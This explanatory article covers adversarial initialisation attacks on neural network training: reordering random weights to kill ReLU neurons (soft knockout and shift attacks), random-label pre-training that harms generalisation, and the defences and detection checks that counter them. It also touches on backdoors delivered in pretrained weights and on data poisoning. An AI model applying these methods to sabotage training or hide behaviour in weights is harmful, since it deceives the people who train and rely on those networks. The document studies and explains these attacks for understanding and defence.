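# Adversarial initialisation and weight-based attacks on neural network training: how they work and how they are detected

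## Initial weights and who supplies them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, most of them called weights. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Each change builds on the one before, so the starting values, called initial weights, matter. Setting them is called initialisation. The person who trains the network seldom picks them by hand. Usually a software library draws them at random, or they come with a model that someone else has already trained. Adversarial initialisation means choosing or altering initial weights to harm whoever trains from them. *Adversarial Initialization*, by Grosse, Trost and colleagues, introduced the term in February 2019 for an attack that reorders random weights so that a network learns badly. Here and below, "the victim" means the person or organisation that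 trains from, or relies on, weights from someone else.

### How a layer computes and learns

A network consists of layers of neurons. A layer takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes ReLU(Wx + b). The matrix W holds one row of weights for each neuron, so Wx gives each neuron a weighted sum of the inputs, and b adds a constant called the bias. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) then replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is the input of the next layer. Grosse and colleagues describe ReLU as the de facto standard of its time, but many later language models use smoother functions instead.

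Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction by replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number called the learning rate. With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight falls by 0.1. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all weights by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. A training run repeats these steps many thousands of times, usually on small batches of examples. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

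Initial weights are random for two reasons, the simpler of which is to break the symmetry between neurons. If all neurons in a layer start with identical weights, they compute the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical throughout training and the layer is no more powerful than a single neuron. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, checks this on a layer of 16 neurons. The gradients of any two neurons differ by exactly 0.00 when the weights are constant, compared with a largest difference of 0.09 to 0.21, depending on the run, when they are random.

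The other reason concerns scale. A neuron with n inputs adds up n products, so the size of its sum grows with n and with the variance of the weights (how widely they spread around zero). ReLU then sets negative sums to zero, which halves the average squared signal. Each layer therefore multiplies that average by about ½ · n · Var(w), and the effect compounds with depth. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) set this factor to 1 and solved for the variance, which gives the He rule of drawing weights with mean zero and variance 2/n. For a layer with 256 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.088.

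Small departures compound across layers. In the ten-layer example of Dive into Deep Learning, where each layer is 256 neurons wide, a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies the squared gradient by 0.0128 at each layer, shrinking it by about seventeen orders of magnitude over nine layers. A standard deviation of 1 gives a factor of 128, and the numbers overflow after a single update. After ten epochs of training on small images of clothing in ten classes, the network's accuracy is 10% with a standard deviation of 0.01, no better than guessing, and 85 to 87% with the He rule. The older Xavier rule, which was not derived for ReLU, reaches 81 to 85% at this depth. He and colleagues found that a 22-layer network learned under either rule, but a 30-layer network stalled completely under Xavier.

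The He rule fixes how widely the weights spread but not which weight goes where, since a set of numbers has the same mean and variance in any order. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) remark in a later version of *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* that users typically do not consider the order at all. An example with four weights shows why it can matter. Suppose one neuron has the weights 0.9 and −0.4 and its neighbour has −0.8 and 0.3. Both produce a positive sum for some inputs between 0 and 1, the usual range for image data. If the same four numbers are rearranged so that one neuron has 0.9 and 0.3 and the other has −0.4 and −0.8, the mean and variance are unchanged, but the second neuron cannot produce a positive sum for any such input.

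### Neurons that training cannot reach

That neuron has weights −0.4 and −0.8 and a bias of zero. For the input (0.5, 0.25), its sum is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so ReLU outputs 0. By the chain rule, the gradient of an incoming weight is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output, times the slope of ReLU at the neuron's sum, times the input that the weight multiplies. ReLU's slope is 0 below zero, so the gradient is 0. The same holds for every other example in the data. The update is then w − η·0 = w, and after a thousand epochs the weights are still −0.4 and −0.8. (Weight decay, an optional extra that pulls all weights towards zero, would shrink them but not make them positive.) The outgoing weights are stuck too, because their gradients contain the neuron's output, 0, as a factor.

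A ReLU neuron is dead if its input is negative for practically all data. According to *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020), when biases are zero, the inputs that a layer typically maps to zero form a cone with its tip at the origin. Multiplying an input by a positive number never moves it out of this cone, so brightening an image does not prevent the zero output.

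It is less clear how much dead neurons matter in ordinary training. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) pointed out that gradient descent will not adjust a unit that never activates, and tested a "leaky" ReLU that has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. In speech recognisers with four hidden layers, the word error rate was 23.6% with plain ReLU and 23.7% with leaky ReLU, so the missing gradient did no visible harm. Dead neurons in the deeper layers can also recover, because their inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which change during training. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a toy case and concludes that ReLU neurons rarely stay dead for a whole training run.

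Both findings concern weights that nobody has tampered with. A dead neuron in the first layer, like the one above, receives only the data as input, so no change elsewhere in the network can revive it. If enough neurons go silent together, the signal stops passing through the network. *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) reproduces a network of ten hidden layers, each two neurons wide, that fails a simple curve-fitting task for this reason. According to the paper, better initialisation makes this failure less likely but cannot revive a neuron that has already gone silent. In a wide network, chance seldom silences enough neurons to cause damage, but someone who chooses the weights can do so deliberately.

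Several later attacks also use parameters that training leaves mostly unchanged, but for different purposes. A hidden behaviour survives further training if the weights that produce it barely change, and a weight that changes only once can preserve information about the training example that changed it.

### Four suppliers

Anyone who trains from scratch gets the initial weights from a library's initialiser, the routine that fills each matrix with numbers. *torch.nn.init* (2019), the reference page for the widely used PyTorch library, lists fourteen initialisers, including two versions of the He rule. If the user chooses none of these, PyTorch uses a default, which for a standard linear layer draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. This gives a variance of 1/(3n), a sixth of what the He rule prescribes, so even checking the spread of the weights requires knowing which rule applies.

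Grosse and colleagues consider an attacker who either breaks in and replaces the library on the victim's computer, or publishes a tampered precompiled copy and waits for downloads. This attacker sets every initial value and can read the shapes of the layers, but knows nothing about the data and cannot control how the victim uses the library. The victim could inspect everything, including the code and the weights before the first training step, and could compare those weights with a fresh draw from another source. Grosse and colleagues assume that most victims do much less, so the victim they consider watches only the mean and variance of the weights and the loss during training, and looks for a fault only if one of these seems odd.

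Attackers do tamper with AI libraries. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models, to the public index from which Python users install software (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026). *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses another compromise of the same package that October. Both attacks targeted passwords and access keys, though, and LiteLLM does not initialise networks. The incidents show that attackers can distribute malicious code through AI packages, but they also suggest why an intruder might not bother with weights, since code running on the victim's machine can steal things of more immediate value.

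A second source of initial weights is a pretrained model, which somebody has already trained and published. The user continues training it on their own, usually much smaller, data set, which is called fine-tuning. The publisher controls every weight, the design of the network and its entire training history, but normally has no influence on the user's data or learning rate. The user can read every number in the file and run the model on any input, but has no standard to compare the weights against. Random weights should look like draws from a known distribution, whereas nobody can work out in advance what a particular trained weight should be.

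In federated learning, a server sends the current weights to many users' devices, such as phones. Each device computes gradients or updated weights on its own data and returns only those, so the data never leaves the device. The server combines the results and begins another round. It therefore supplies initial weights in every round, can change them in response to what the devices return, and could in principle send different weights to different users. A user can examine the weights that arrive if the software on the device allows it, but cannot recompute the combined update without the other users' contributions.

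A company may also hire someone to train a network from its data and specification. The trainer then controls the initial weights, the random numbers used to generate them, and the rest of the training. The company can read the final weights and measure the network's accuracy on held-out examples, but it cannot tell what the initial weights were unless the trainer keeps records that the company can verify.

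### Four aims

Attackers who control initial weights can have different goals. The attacker in Grosse and colleagues wants to make training take longer or reduce the final accuracy. Accuracy must stay better than guessing, because a victim whose network learned nothing would look for the cause. If the network learns poorly, the victim may just conclude that the problem is hard or that there is too little data.

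An attacker may instead aim to make the network generalise worse. A network generalises when it does well on examples it has not seen, and it overfits when it matches its training examples closely but makes more errors on new ones. Training can then look successful, because the damage appears only on held-out data. Grosse and colleagues attribute an attack of this type, also from 2019, to Liu and colleagues and consider it the milder of the two. That ranking is fair by lost accuracy, but an overfitted network may be harder to recognise as sabotage.

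A backdoor need not reduce a network's accuracy. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern or change known to the attacker, in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. For example, a classifier might sort photographs correctly except when a small yellow square appears in one corner. Testing on ordinary photographs will not reveal the backdoor, however many the victim uses.

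In data theft, the attacker wants the victim's training examples and isn't trying to change the model's behaviour, so the finished network may work perfectly well for its owner. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, uses the term "data reconstruction" for recovering such records through access to a model.

A supplier's possible aims depend on what it can access. Tampering with an initialiser does not by itself return any information from the victim, so it suits sabotage better than theft. A federated server receives gradients computed from private data in every round, and work from 2021 to 2026 has looked for weights that make those gradients reveal the data. The publisher of a pretrained model can learn about the fine-tuning data only if it later gets some access to the fine-tuned version. A hired trainer already has the data, so the main worry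 is a backdoor. The first papers on adversarial initialisation dealt only with lost accuracy, slower training and overfitting; hidden behaviour and data theft were first studied in other lines of research.

All of these attacks differ from data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training examples. Duddu and colleagues define poisoning as inserting malicious records into the training set, and treat backdoors as a variant in which those records carry the trigger. Many backdoors are made this way, including some in published models whose makers trained them on doctored examples. But a person who downloads such a model receives the backdoor in the weights, so removing suspicious records from their own fine-tuning data does not remove it. A poisoner also needs access to the victim's data, or to a source from which the victim collects it, while the attacker described by Grosse and colleagues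 needs to know only the shapes of the weight matrices.

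## February 2019: reordering random weights so that a network learns badly

Kathrin Grosse, Thomas Trost, Marius Mosbach, Michael Backes and Dietrich Klakow, researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, wrote the February 2019 paper on adversarial initialisation. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2020) presented a shorter, peer-reviewed account, *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, at ICANN, a conference on neural networks. The group revised the longer preprint in November 2020. The main attacks are the same in all versions.

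Grosse describes how the idea developed in her doctoral dissertation, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?* (2020). She first used numerical optimisation to find weights that switch neurons off. Trost extended this to reordering ordinary random weights and worked out the statistics. Mosbach then suggested a variant that gives the attacker finer control over how much of the network keeps working.

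### Sabotage that ordinary checks miss

Grosse and colleagues imagine a company applying deep learning to a new problem, and a competitor that gets a tampered library onto the company's computers. The mediocre results may mislead the developers into spending longer on the problem, releasing a worse product or giving up. The attack works only if the company has no good estimate of what accuracy to expect.

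Somebody who controls the library could also use cruder methods, but a victim would find them too easily. Shrinking or enlarging all the weights would make gradients vanish or explode, but it would also visibly change the variance of the weights. The library could build smaller layers than the user asked for, but the user would see the wrong shapes in the saved model. It could also override the learning rate or the dropout rate (dropout randomly switches off connections during training), but users adjust both while tuning a network and would probably notice that their changes had no effect. Grosse and colleagues tried some of these methods and found that they did harm. For example, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 slowed training and lowered accuracy.

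The researchers therefore require the attacker to preserve the shape, mean and variance of every weight matrix. Reordering the weights within a matrix preserves all three exactly. The tampered initialiser handles one matrix at a time, in the order the user's program creates them.

### Crossing two layers

The basic attack works on two consecutive layers:

y = ReLU(B · ReLU(Ax + a) + b)

Here A and B are the weight matrices, and a and b are the biases. If the first layer has m neurons with n inputs each, A has m rows and n columns, and B has m columns, one for each of those neurons.

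The attacker lets the library draw A at random, then sorts its entries into small and large ones by signed value, so −0.8 counts as smaller than −0.1. The small entries go into the upper rows of A and the large ones into the lower rows, in random order within each block. If the inputs are not negative, the neurons in the upper rows have negative sums and output zero. The neurons in the lower rows still work, so the attacker also rearranges the second matrix, B. Its large, positive entries go into the left-hand columns, which multiply the zeros from the upper neurons, and its small, negative entries go into the right-hand columns, which multiply the outputs of the working neurons.

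Suppose A contains the four weights from the earlier example, arranged as the rows (−0.4, −0.8) and (0.9, 0.3), and all biases are zero. For the same input as before, (0.5, 0.25), the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525. Suppose the library drew 0.7, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.6 for B, and the attacker arranges them as the rows (0.7, −0.2) and (0.5, −0.6). The second layer's sums are then 0.7 · 0 − 0.2 · 0.525 = −0.105 and 0.5 · 0 − 0.6 · 0.525 = −0.315. Both sums are negative, so both outputs are zero. They would also be zero for any other input without negative entries.

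Training cannot repair this. The slope of ReLU is zero at both of the second layer's sums, so B receives no gradient. The gradient for A and any earlier layers has to pass through the second layer, so they receive none either. Later layers still learn, but they get the same input for every example, so they can only learn to give the same answer every time. One crossed pair anywhere in the network is enough to cut off the signal.

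Grosse and colleagues also calculate how often an honest draw would produce such an arrangement. If a fraction r of the mn entries counts as small, the probability that all of them land in the upper rows is

(r·mn)! · ((1 − r)·mn)! / (mn)!

where 8!, for example, means 8 · 7 · … · 1. A 4 by 4 matrix has 16 entries. With an even split the probability is 8! · 8!/16!, or one in 12,870. The first layer of the networks that the researchers trained on images has 392 rows and 784 columns, and the same formula gives one in a number with about 92,500 digits. The 2019 version counts it in the attacker's favour that a reordered matrix could in principle have arisen by chance. At this size, however, chance is not a credible explanation. The attacker has to rely on nobody checking the order, since a plot of the matrix would show the two blocks at once.

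### How likely a neuron is to be off

The statistical analysis starts from weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Sorting gives the two blocks different means, and the mean of the small block is

μ_S = −σ / (√2 · r · g(r)), where g(r) = √π · exp((erf⁻¹(2r − 1))²)

The function erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which measures areas under the normal curve. For an even split, r = ½, so erf⁻¹(0) = 0 and g(r) = √π. The weights in the block then have a mean of −σ · √(2/π), or about −0.798σ, and a variance of σ² · (1 − 2/π), or about 0.363σ². The average of 784 untampered weights has a standard deviation of σ/28, or about 0.036σ, so the mean of a tampered row is about 22 standard deviations from its expected value, even though the mean of the whole matrix is unchanged.

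The next step is the neuron's sum, h. Write μ_x and σ_x for the mean and standard deviation of the inputs, and take the bias as zero. The mean of h is n · μ_x · μ_S, and its variance is n times the sum of μ_S²σ_x², σ_S²σ_x² and σ_S²μ_x², where σ_S² is the variance within the small block. At an even split, dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

−0.798 · √n / √(σ_x²/μ_x² + 0.363)

The weights' own standard deviation cancels out, so using a different rule for the spread of the weights would not help the victim.

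Grosse and colleagues plot several cases in which σ_x²/μ_x² is 2. With that value and n = 784 inputs, the sum's mean divided by its standard deviation is −0.798 · 28/1.537, or about −14.5. If the sum is normally distributed, the probability that it is positive is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The formula gives a 98% chance that the neuron is off with 16 inputs, and an 85% chance with 4.

These figures rest on the assumptions that all inputs have the same mean and variance, that the inputs are independent of the weights and uncorrelated with each other, and that n is large enough for the sum to be roughly normal. Images do not fit these assumptions well, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and the pixels at the edges of a digit image are almost always black. Therefore, 4 in 10⁴⁸ is not a realistic error rate.

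With an even split, practically every weight in a small row is negative, so if no input is negative and the bias is zero, the sum can never be positive, however the pixels are distributed. The bias makes only a slight difference. The dense networks in the experiments (those in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer) start with biases of 0.1. Under the He rule, σ is √(2/784), or about 0.05, for 784 inputs, so the average weight in a small row is about −0.04. Pixel values that add up to about 2.5 therefore cancel the bias, which takes two or three white pixels out of 784.

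The requirement that inputs are not negative matters more. Grosse and colleagues assume values between 0 and 1, but some people also subtract the average brightness, so that negative and positive inputs roughly balance. The mean of h is then close to zero, and the neuron is on for about half of the images. The claim that the data hardly affect the attack therefore depends on how the victim prepares the data. In a deeper network, the attacker could avoid this problem by starting one layer later, since ReLU outputs are never negative.

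The researchers carry out this calculation only for the first layer. They report that neurons in the second layer are also off with high probability, but omit the longer formulas.

### Leaving part of the network working

With an even split, the network learns nothing, so the attacker has to weaken the attack to avoid suspicion. The group proposed two ways to do this.

The soft knockout attack shrinks the blocks that hold the smallest weights. With r = 0.25, the smallest quarter of A's entries fills the first quarter of its rows, and the smallest quarter of B's entries fills the last quarter of its columns. The middle half of the first-layer neurons then work and have outgoing weights that are positive on average, so some signal may get through.

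How much signal gets through, and therefore the network's chance of learning, depends sharply on r. The block means give a rough estimate if we assume that all working neurons in the first layer have the same output. In a network with 392 first-layer neurons and r = 0.2, a second-layer neuron receives signals from about 235 neurons through weights that average 0.35σ and from 78 neurons through weights that average −1.40σ (σ now refers to B). The total averages −27σ, with a standard deviation of about 12σ. Each second-layer neuron therefore has a 1 to 2% chance of being on, and if there are 49 of them, the odds that at least one works are roughly even. At r = 0.25, the average is −42σ with a standard deviation of 11σ, and the chance that any of the 49 works falls below 1%.

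The shift attack keeps the even split but moves the columns of B sideways by s places, wrapping around at the end. Some of the positive columns now line up with active neurons. In the example above, a shift of one turns the rows of B into (−0.2, 0.7) and (−0.6, 0.5), and the outputs become about 0.37 and 0.26 instead of zero. According to Grosse and colleagues, the shift in a dense network equals the number of neurons that stay active, so the attacker can set the network's capacity almost directly.

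The written description does not quite explain that count. About 196 of the 392 first-layer neurons still work, so after a shift of 8, a second-layer neuron would receive 8 positive contributions and about 188 negative ones of similar size, and would still be off. The sources also differ on the procedure. The 2019 version moves the columns of every second matrix, whereas Grosse's dissertation moves the rows of the other matrices. The code behind the experiments presumably arranged the weights somewhat differently from the sketch, but the results are consistent with s being the number of working neurons.

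Both variants also apply to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. Each filter produces a grid of outputs, called a channel, and each filter in the next layer has a separate slice of weights for every incoming channel. The attacker puts the small weights into half of the first layer's filters, which switches off half the channels. In the second layer, the attacker places each filter's negative weights on the channels that still work and its positive weights on the ones that are switched off. To let some signal through, the attacker shifts the slices within a chosen number of filters.

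### What happened in training

The group tested the attacks on three sets of small images, each with ten classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of things such as trucks, cars and planes. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained dense networks with hidden layers of 392 and 49 neurons for 300 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, for 200 epochs. They drew the initial weights of all networks using the He rule and trained with Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent.

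For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random draw) and compared them with 50 clean networks trained from the same seeds. They recorded each network's best test accuracy during training and the epoch in which it occurred. This measure favours the victim, who would not normally know the best time to stop training.

Soft knockout was hard to control on dense networks. With r above 0.3, every network stayed at the level of guessing, and some networks also failed completely at 0.25. At 0.2, most reached normal accuracy, although they took longer on average. The researchers think a network can recover as soon as some of its weights have a chance of changing. This agrees with the estimate above, in which the chance that any second-layer neuron works changes steeply between 0.2 and 0.25. An attacker can't easily use this method to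 produce a mediocre network, because the network will probably either learn nothing or end up fine.

On LeNet, the same attack did partial damage. The researchers used r = 0.2 in every second layer and 0.5 in the others, and the best accuracy fell below 50%. The networks usually reached their best accuracy at the beginning of training and then got worse.

The shift attack was more useful to an attacker. With shifts of 4 and 8, the dense networks reached at most about 50% accuracy, compared with over 98% for a clean network on MNIST and over 90% on Fashion-MNIST. Training on Fashion-MNIST also took around 50 epochs longer. The effect on training time was less clear on MNIST, because several networks failed outright and their "best" epoch was therefore at the start. Ten working neurons were enough for full accuracy on MNIST, and twelve were enough on Fashion-MNIST.

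LeNet reaches about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With a shift of 8, average accuracy was around 43% when the researchers shifted one filter and around 50% when they shifted sixteen, half of those available. This order is expected, since each shifted filter lets more signal through. With a shift of 4, most networks failed regardless of how many filters were shifted. The attack did not reliably slow LeNet's training, and networks with one shifted filter reached their best accuracy sooner than clean ones.

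An attacker can cause serious damage without seeing the data, but choosing the right size of shift is harder. On the dense networks, a shift of 8 halves the accuracy and a shift of 12 has no effect, while on CIFAR-10 a shift of 4 already does enough damage to be noticed. The right setting depends on how difficult the task is, which the attacker does not know. Grosse and colleagues suggest inferring the difficulty from the size of the layers, because people build larger networks for harder problems, and keeping a suitable fraction of the connections active, but they did not test such a rule. They also point out that a victim who enlarges the network until it learns ends up with one that is larger than necessary and slower to train.

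Some of the clean networks also did badly, reaching only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, far below what is normal for these data sets. A single poor result from this set-up could therefore be bad luck. But a tampered library reorders every draw, so it keeps giving poor results when the victim retrains with new seeds, whereas a clean library would soon give a good one.

The attack does not seem to depend on the details of the training setup. The group got similar results with the Xavier rule, and found little difference between Adam and plain gradient descent on smaller networks. They tried four learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.01 on MNIST with a shift of 4, and the best accuracy never rose above about 55%.

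The choice of network may matter more. The group reports no tests with batch normalisation or residual connections, both of which were already common in image recognition by 2019. Batch normalisation, in its usual position before ReLU, takes each neuron's sums and subtracts their average over the current batch of examples. A neuron whose sums are all negative would then be on for roughly half the batch. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so a blocked pair of layers would no longer cut off the signal. Both should weaken the attack considerably, but results from LeNet and two-layer dense networks don't show by how much.

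### Small networks and sigmoid neurons

Reordering works less well on very small networks, which have too few weights for the averages to be dependable. The group tested such networks on two datasets. Credit has 690 loan applications with 14 features each, and Spam has 4,601 emails with 56 features each. The hidden layers had 7 neurons for Credit and 28 for Spam. Even with r = 0.45, soft knockout had little effect on accuracy, and some of the Spam networks improved slightly. Training did take longer on average.

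For such networks the researchers went back to Grosse's original approach. An optimiser searches for new weights, instead of reordering the old ones, to make the network's total output as small as possible. The search keeps the Frobenius norm of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) constant, so that the new weights have the same overall size as the old ones. Although this in principle requires the victim's data and the whole network, uniformly random inputs and freshly drawn matrices in place of the later layers worked well enough, and the search took less than a second. As with soft knockout on the larger dense networks, the attacked networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy more slowly, so the method can stop a small network from learning but can't easily leave it with mediocre accuracy.

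The researchers also attacked networks that use the sigmoid function, which maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sigmoid neuron never switches off completely, so the attack makes the gradients vanish instead. It sets nearly all weights close to zero and gives a single line of the matrix large values, chosen so that the mean and variance match those of an ordinary random initialisation. On MNIST, the best accuracy stayed slightly below 70%. On Credit, accuracy hardly changed, but some networks needed up to 2,000 epochs instead of about 1,200. The attack changes the values of the weights, so it is not a reordering, and a histogram would expose it. It does show that adversarial initialisation can work without dead ReLU neurons.

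### Using soft knockout to make poisoned data

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up attack that does not require control of the victim's weights. The attacker applies soft knockout to their own copy of a network and uses the damaged copy to create harmful training examples. They compute the gradient that the copy produces for genuine images of one class, then adjust an artificial image until its gradient points in nearly the same direction, and give it that class's label. The victim starts from ordinary random weights and shuffles the data, so the attack works only through the added images.

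In each test, the researchers added 200 such images, all labelled with the same digit, to the 60,000 training images of MNIST. After five epochs, accuracy was around 87% for eight of the ten digits, compared with about 96% for clean training. For the other two, it recovered to the clean level or close to it. When they added 200 images for every digit at once, 2,000 in all, accuracy also returned to nearly normal.

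These results are weak evidence about soft knockout itself. Each figure comes from a single training run, and five epochs is short. Li and colleagues also made poisoned images from a second copy, which they had damaged only slightly by reordering its training examples, and those images did about as much harm. They compared both versions with clean training but not with images made from an undamaged copy, so it is unclear whether dead neurons in the copy contribute to the harm. A network would also lose about nine points if it stopped recognising one digit out of ten, which could happen without any neurons dying.

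## June 2019: initial weights trained on random labels

Four months after the reordering paper, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, described another way to make harmful initial weights, by first training the network on randomly labelled images. They also called the result an adversarial initialisation, but they were studying why large neural networks generalise and had no attacker in mind. It was Grosse and colleagues who described the method as an attack.

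*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image classifiers can fit completely random labels when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. A network that can memorise random labels could also memorise the true ones and then fail on new images, yet this seldom happens. Many researchers explained this by arguing that SGD's randomness steers training towards simple solutions. Liu and colleagues tested this idea by starting SGD from a solution that was already complicated.

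### Two rounds of training

To prepare the weights, Liu and colleagues make R copies of each of the victim's training images, set a random N% of the pixels in each copy to zero, and give each copy a label drawn uniformly at random, ignoring its true label. Two copies of the same truck may be labelled "frog" and "plane". They then train a network on these copies with plain SGD until it fits every label or stops improving. A second round of training starts from the resulting weights and uses the original images with their true labels.

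With 10% of the pixels blanked, final test accuracy under plain SGD fell as the number of copies, R, increased, quickly at low values of R and more slowly after that. The computation needed to prepare the weights grows in proportion to R.

In a small example from the paper, a network learns to distinguish two well-separated clouds of 50 points each. Ordinary training puts the boundary about midway between the clouds. Training on random labels produces an extremely complicated boundary that passes very close to individual points. When the true labels replace the random ones, SGD adjusts this boundary just enough to classify every point correctly, so it remains more complicated than necessary.

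### Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained four convolutional architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), CINIC-10 (90,000 training images) and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection that they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They ran every combination with five random seeds.

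ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 84.8% on CIFAR-10 from a random start and 56.0% from the adversarial one. Its training accuracy was 100% in both cases. Test accuracy fell by as much as 40% on CIFAR-100, while DenseNet40 lost less accuracy than the other architectures. The networks fitted the true labels about equally fast from either start, so a victim could not detect the attack from the training speed or the final training accuracy.

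These figures are for plain SGD, which few practitioners would use. Standard training adds three things. Data augmentation shows the network randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image. L2 regularisation is weight decay in the form of a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Liu and colleagues tried every combination for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with these average test accuracies:

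| Added to plain SGD in the second round | Random start | Adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| L2 regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and L2 regularisation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| L2 regularisation and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

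Any one of the three removes most of the damage, and any two leave a gap of less than one point. L2 regularisation is the least dependable on its own, because its results from the adversarial start had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

In 2021, Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues published a reproduction under the same title as the original, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, after rewriting the experiment in different software. They confirmed the main result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, again with five seeds, both for plain SGD and for SGD with all three additions. They also found that the original code blanks only one colour channel of a chosen pixel, which leaves coloured specks instead of black ones. They could not reproduce some of the original measurements of model complexity, and they objected to the word "global" in the title because perfect training accuracy does not prove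 that a network has reached a global minimum, where the loss is as low as possible. Neither problem affects the accuracy figures.

The remedy also works in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, one such method. Starting from weights trained on random labels gave worse results than starting from random weights when both used plain SGD, but nearly the same test accuracy when both used augmentation, L2 regularisation and momentum.

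### Why plain SGD stays near the bad start

Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training. They defined the distance between two sets of weights as

d(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm (the overall size of the weights) and W₂ is the later set. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved a distance of 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the adversarial one. A network that can already separate individual training images needs only small changes to give them new labels. Once it fits them all, the loss is close to zero and so are the gradients, and nothing pushes the weights towards a simpler solution.

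With all three additions, the distance from the adversarial start was 12.4. The formula divides by the size of the final weights, so the starting weights must have been between 11.4 and 13.4 times as large as the final ones. Much of the distance is therefore shrinkage, an expected effect of L2 regularisation.

The published settings give a rough idea of how quickly the penalty erases the initial weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, the penalty alone multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.00005 at each step. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 391 steps, and the learning rate stays at 0.1 for 150 epochs, after which about 5% of the original values would be left. Momentum of 0.9 makes a steady pull about ten times stronger, so adding it would leave practically nothing. This fits the table, where L2 regularisation alone gives a partial and erratic recovery and adding momentum gives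 a nearly complete one.

With augmentation, by contrast, a network that has fitted one version of an image is trained on another in the next epoch, so the loss stays above zero until the network has learned something that holds for all the versions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation plays a far larger part in generalisation than researchers had assumed. The momentum result does not fit this conclusion well, because momentum does not penalise complicated models, yet on its own it narrowed the gap to 0.2 points. Momentum may help mainly by making the steps larger, and Liu and colleagues note that an unusually large learning rate could probably let plain SGD escape a bad initialisation. They used standard learning rates to isolate the effect of regularisation. The experiments clearly show that standard training escapes these initial weights, but they do not show that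 regularisation is the only reason.

### When random labels help

Other researchers have recommended pre-training on random labels. *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues, 2018) proposed making networks memorise arbitrary labels to make use of large collections of unlabelled images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found that networks pre-trained on random labels often learn a later task faster than networks that start from scratch.

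Maennel and colleagues trace the benefit to the early layers. Small patches of natural images vary much more in some directions than in others; for example, neighbouring pixels tend to get brighter together. They prove, for idealised data, that training on random labels aligns the main directions of variation in the first layer's weights with those of the data. They also drew new first-layer filters at random with the same pattern of variation, and these sped up training almost as much as the trained filters did. In a network with three convolutional layers, initialising all three in a similar way raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%. After 1,000 steps the advantage was three points, 56% against 53%.

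This "positive" effect concerns speed, whereas Liu and colleagues measured final accuracy, so the two findings are compatible. Maennel and colleagues also mention a lower final test accuracy on true labels in their opening example, though they did not investigate it. Their set-up differed from Liu and colleagues' in ways that could matter. They used different images in the two rounds, so the network never had to unlearn a wrong label for an image it had memorised. They also scaled the weights back to their original overall size after the first round, used momentum throughout and left out augmentation.

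Training on random labels slowed later training in some of their experiments, which they attribute to neurons in the later layers. When the task changed, many of these neurons abruptly and permanently stopped responding to almost all images, which reduced the network's capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem. These neurons resemble the dead neurons in the reordering attack, but here they are an unintended side effect of training.

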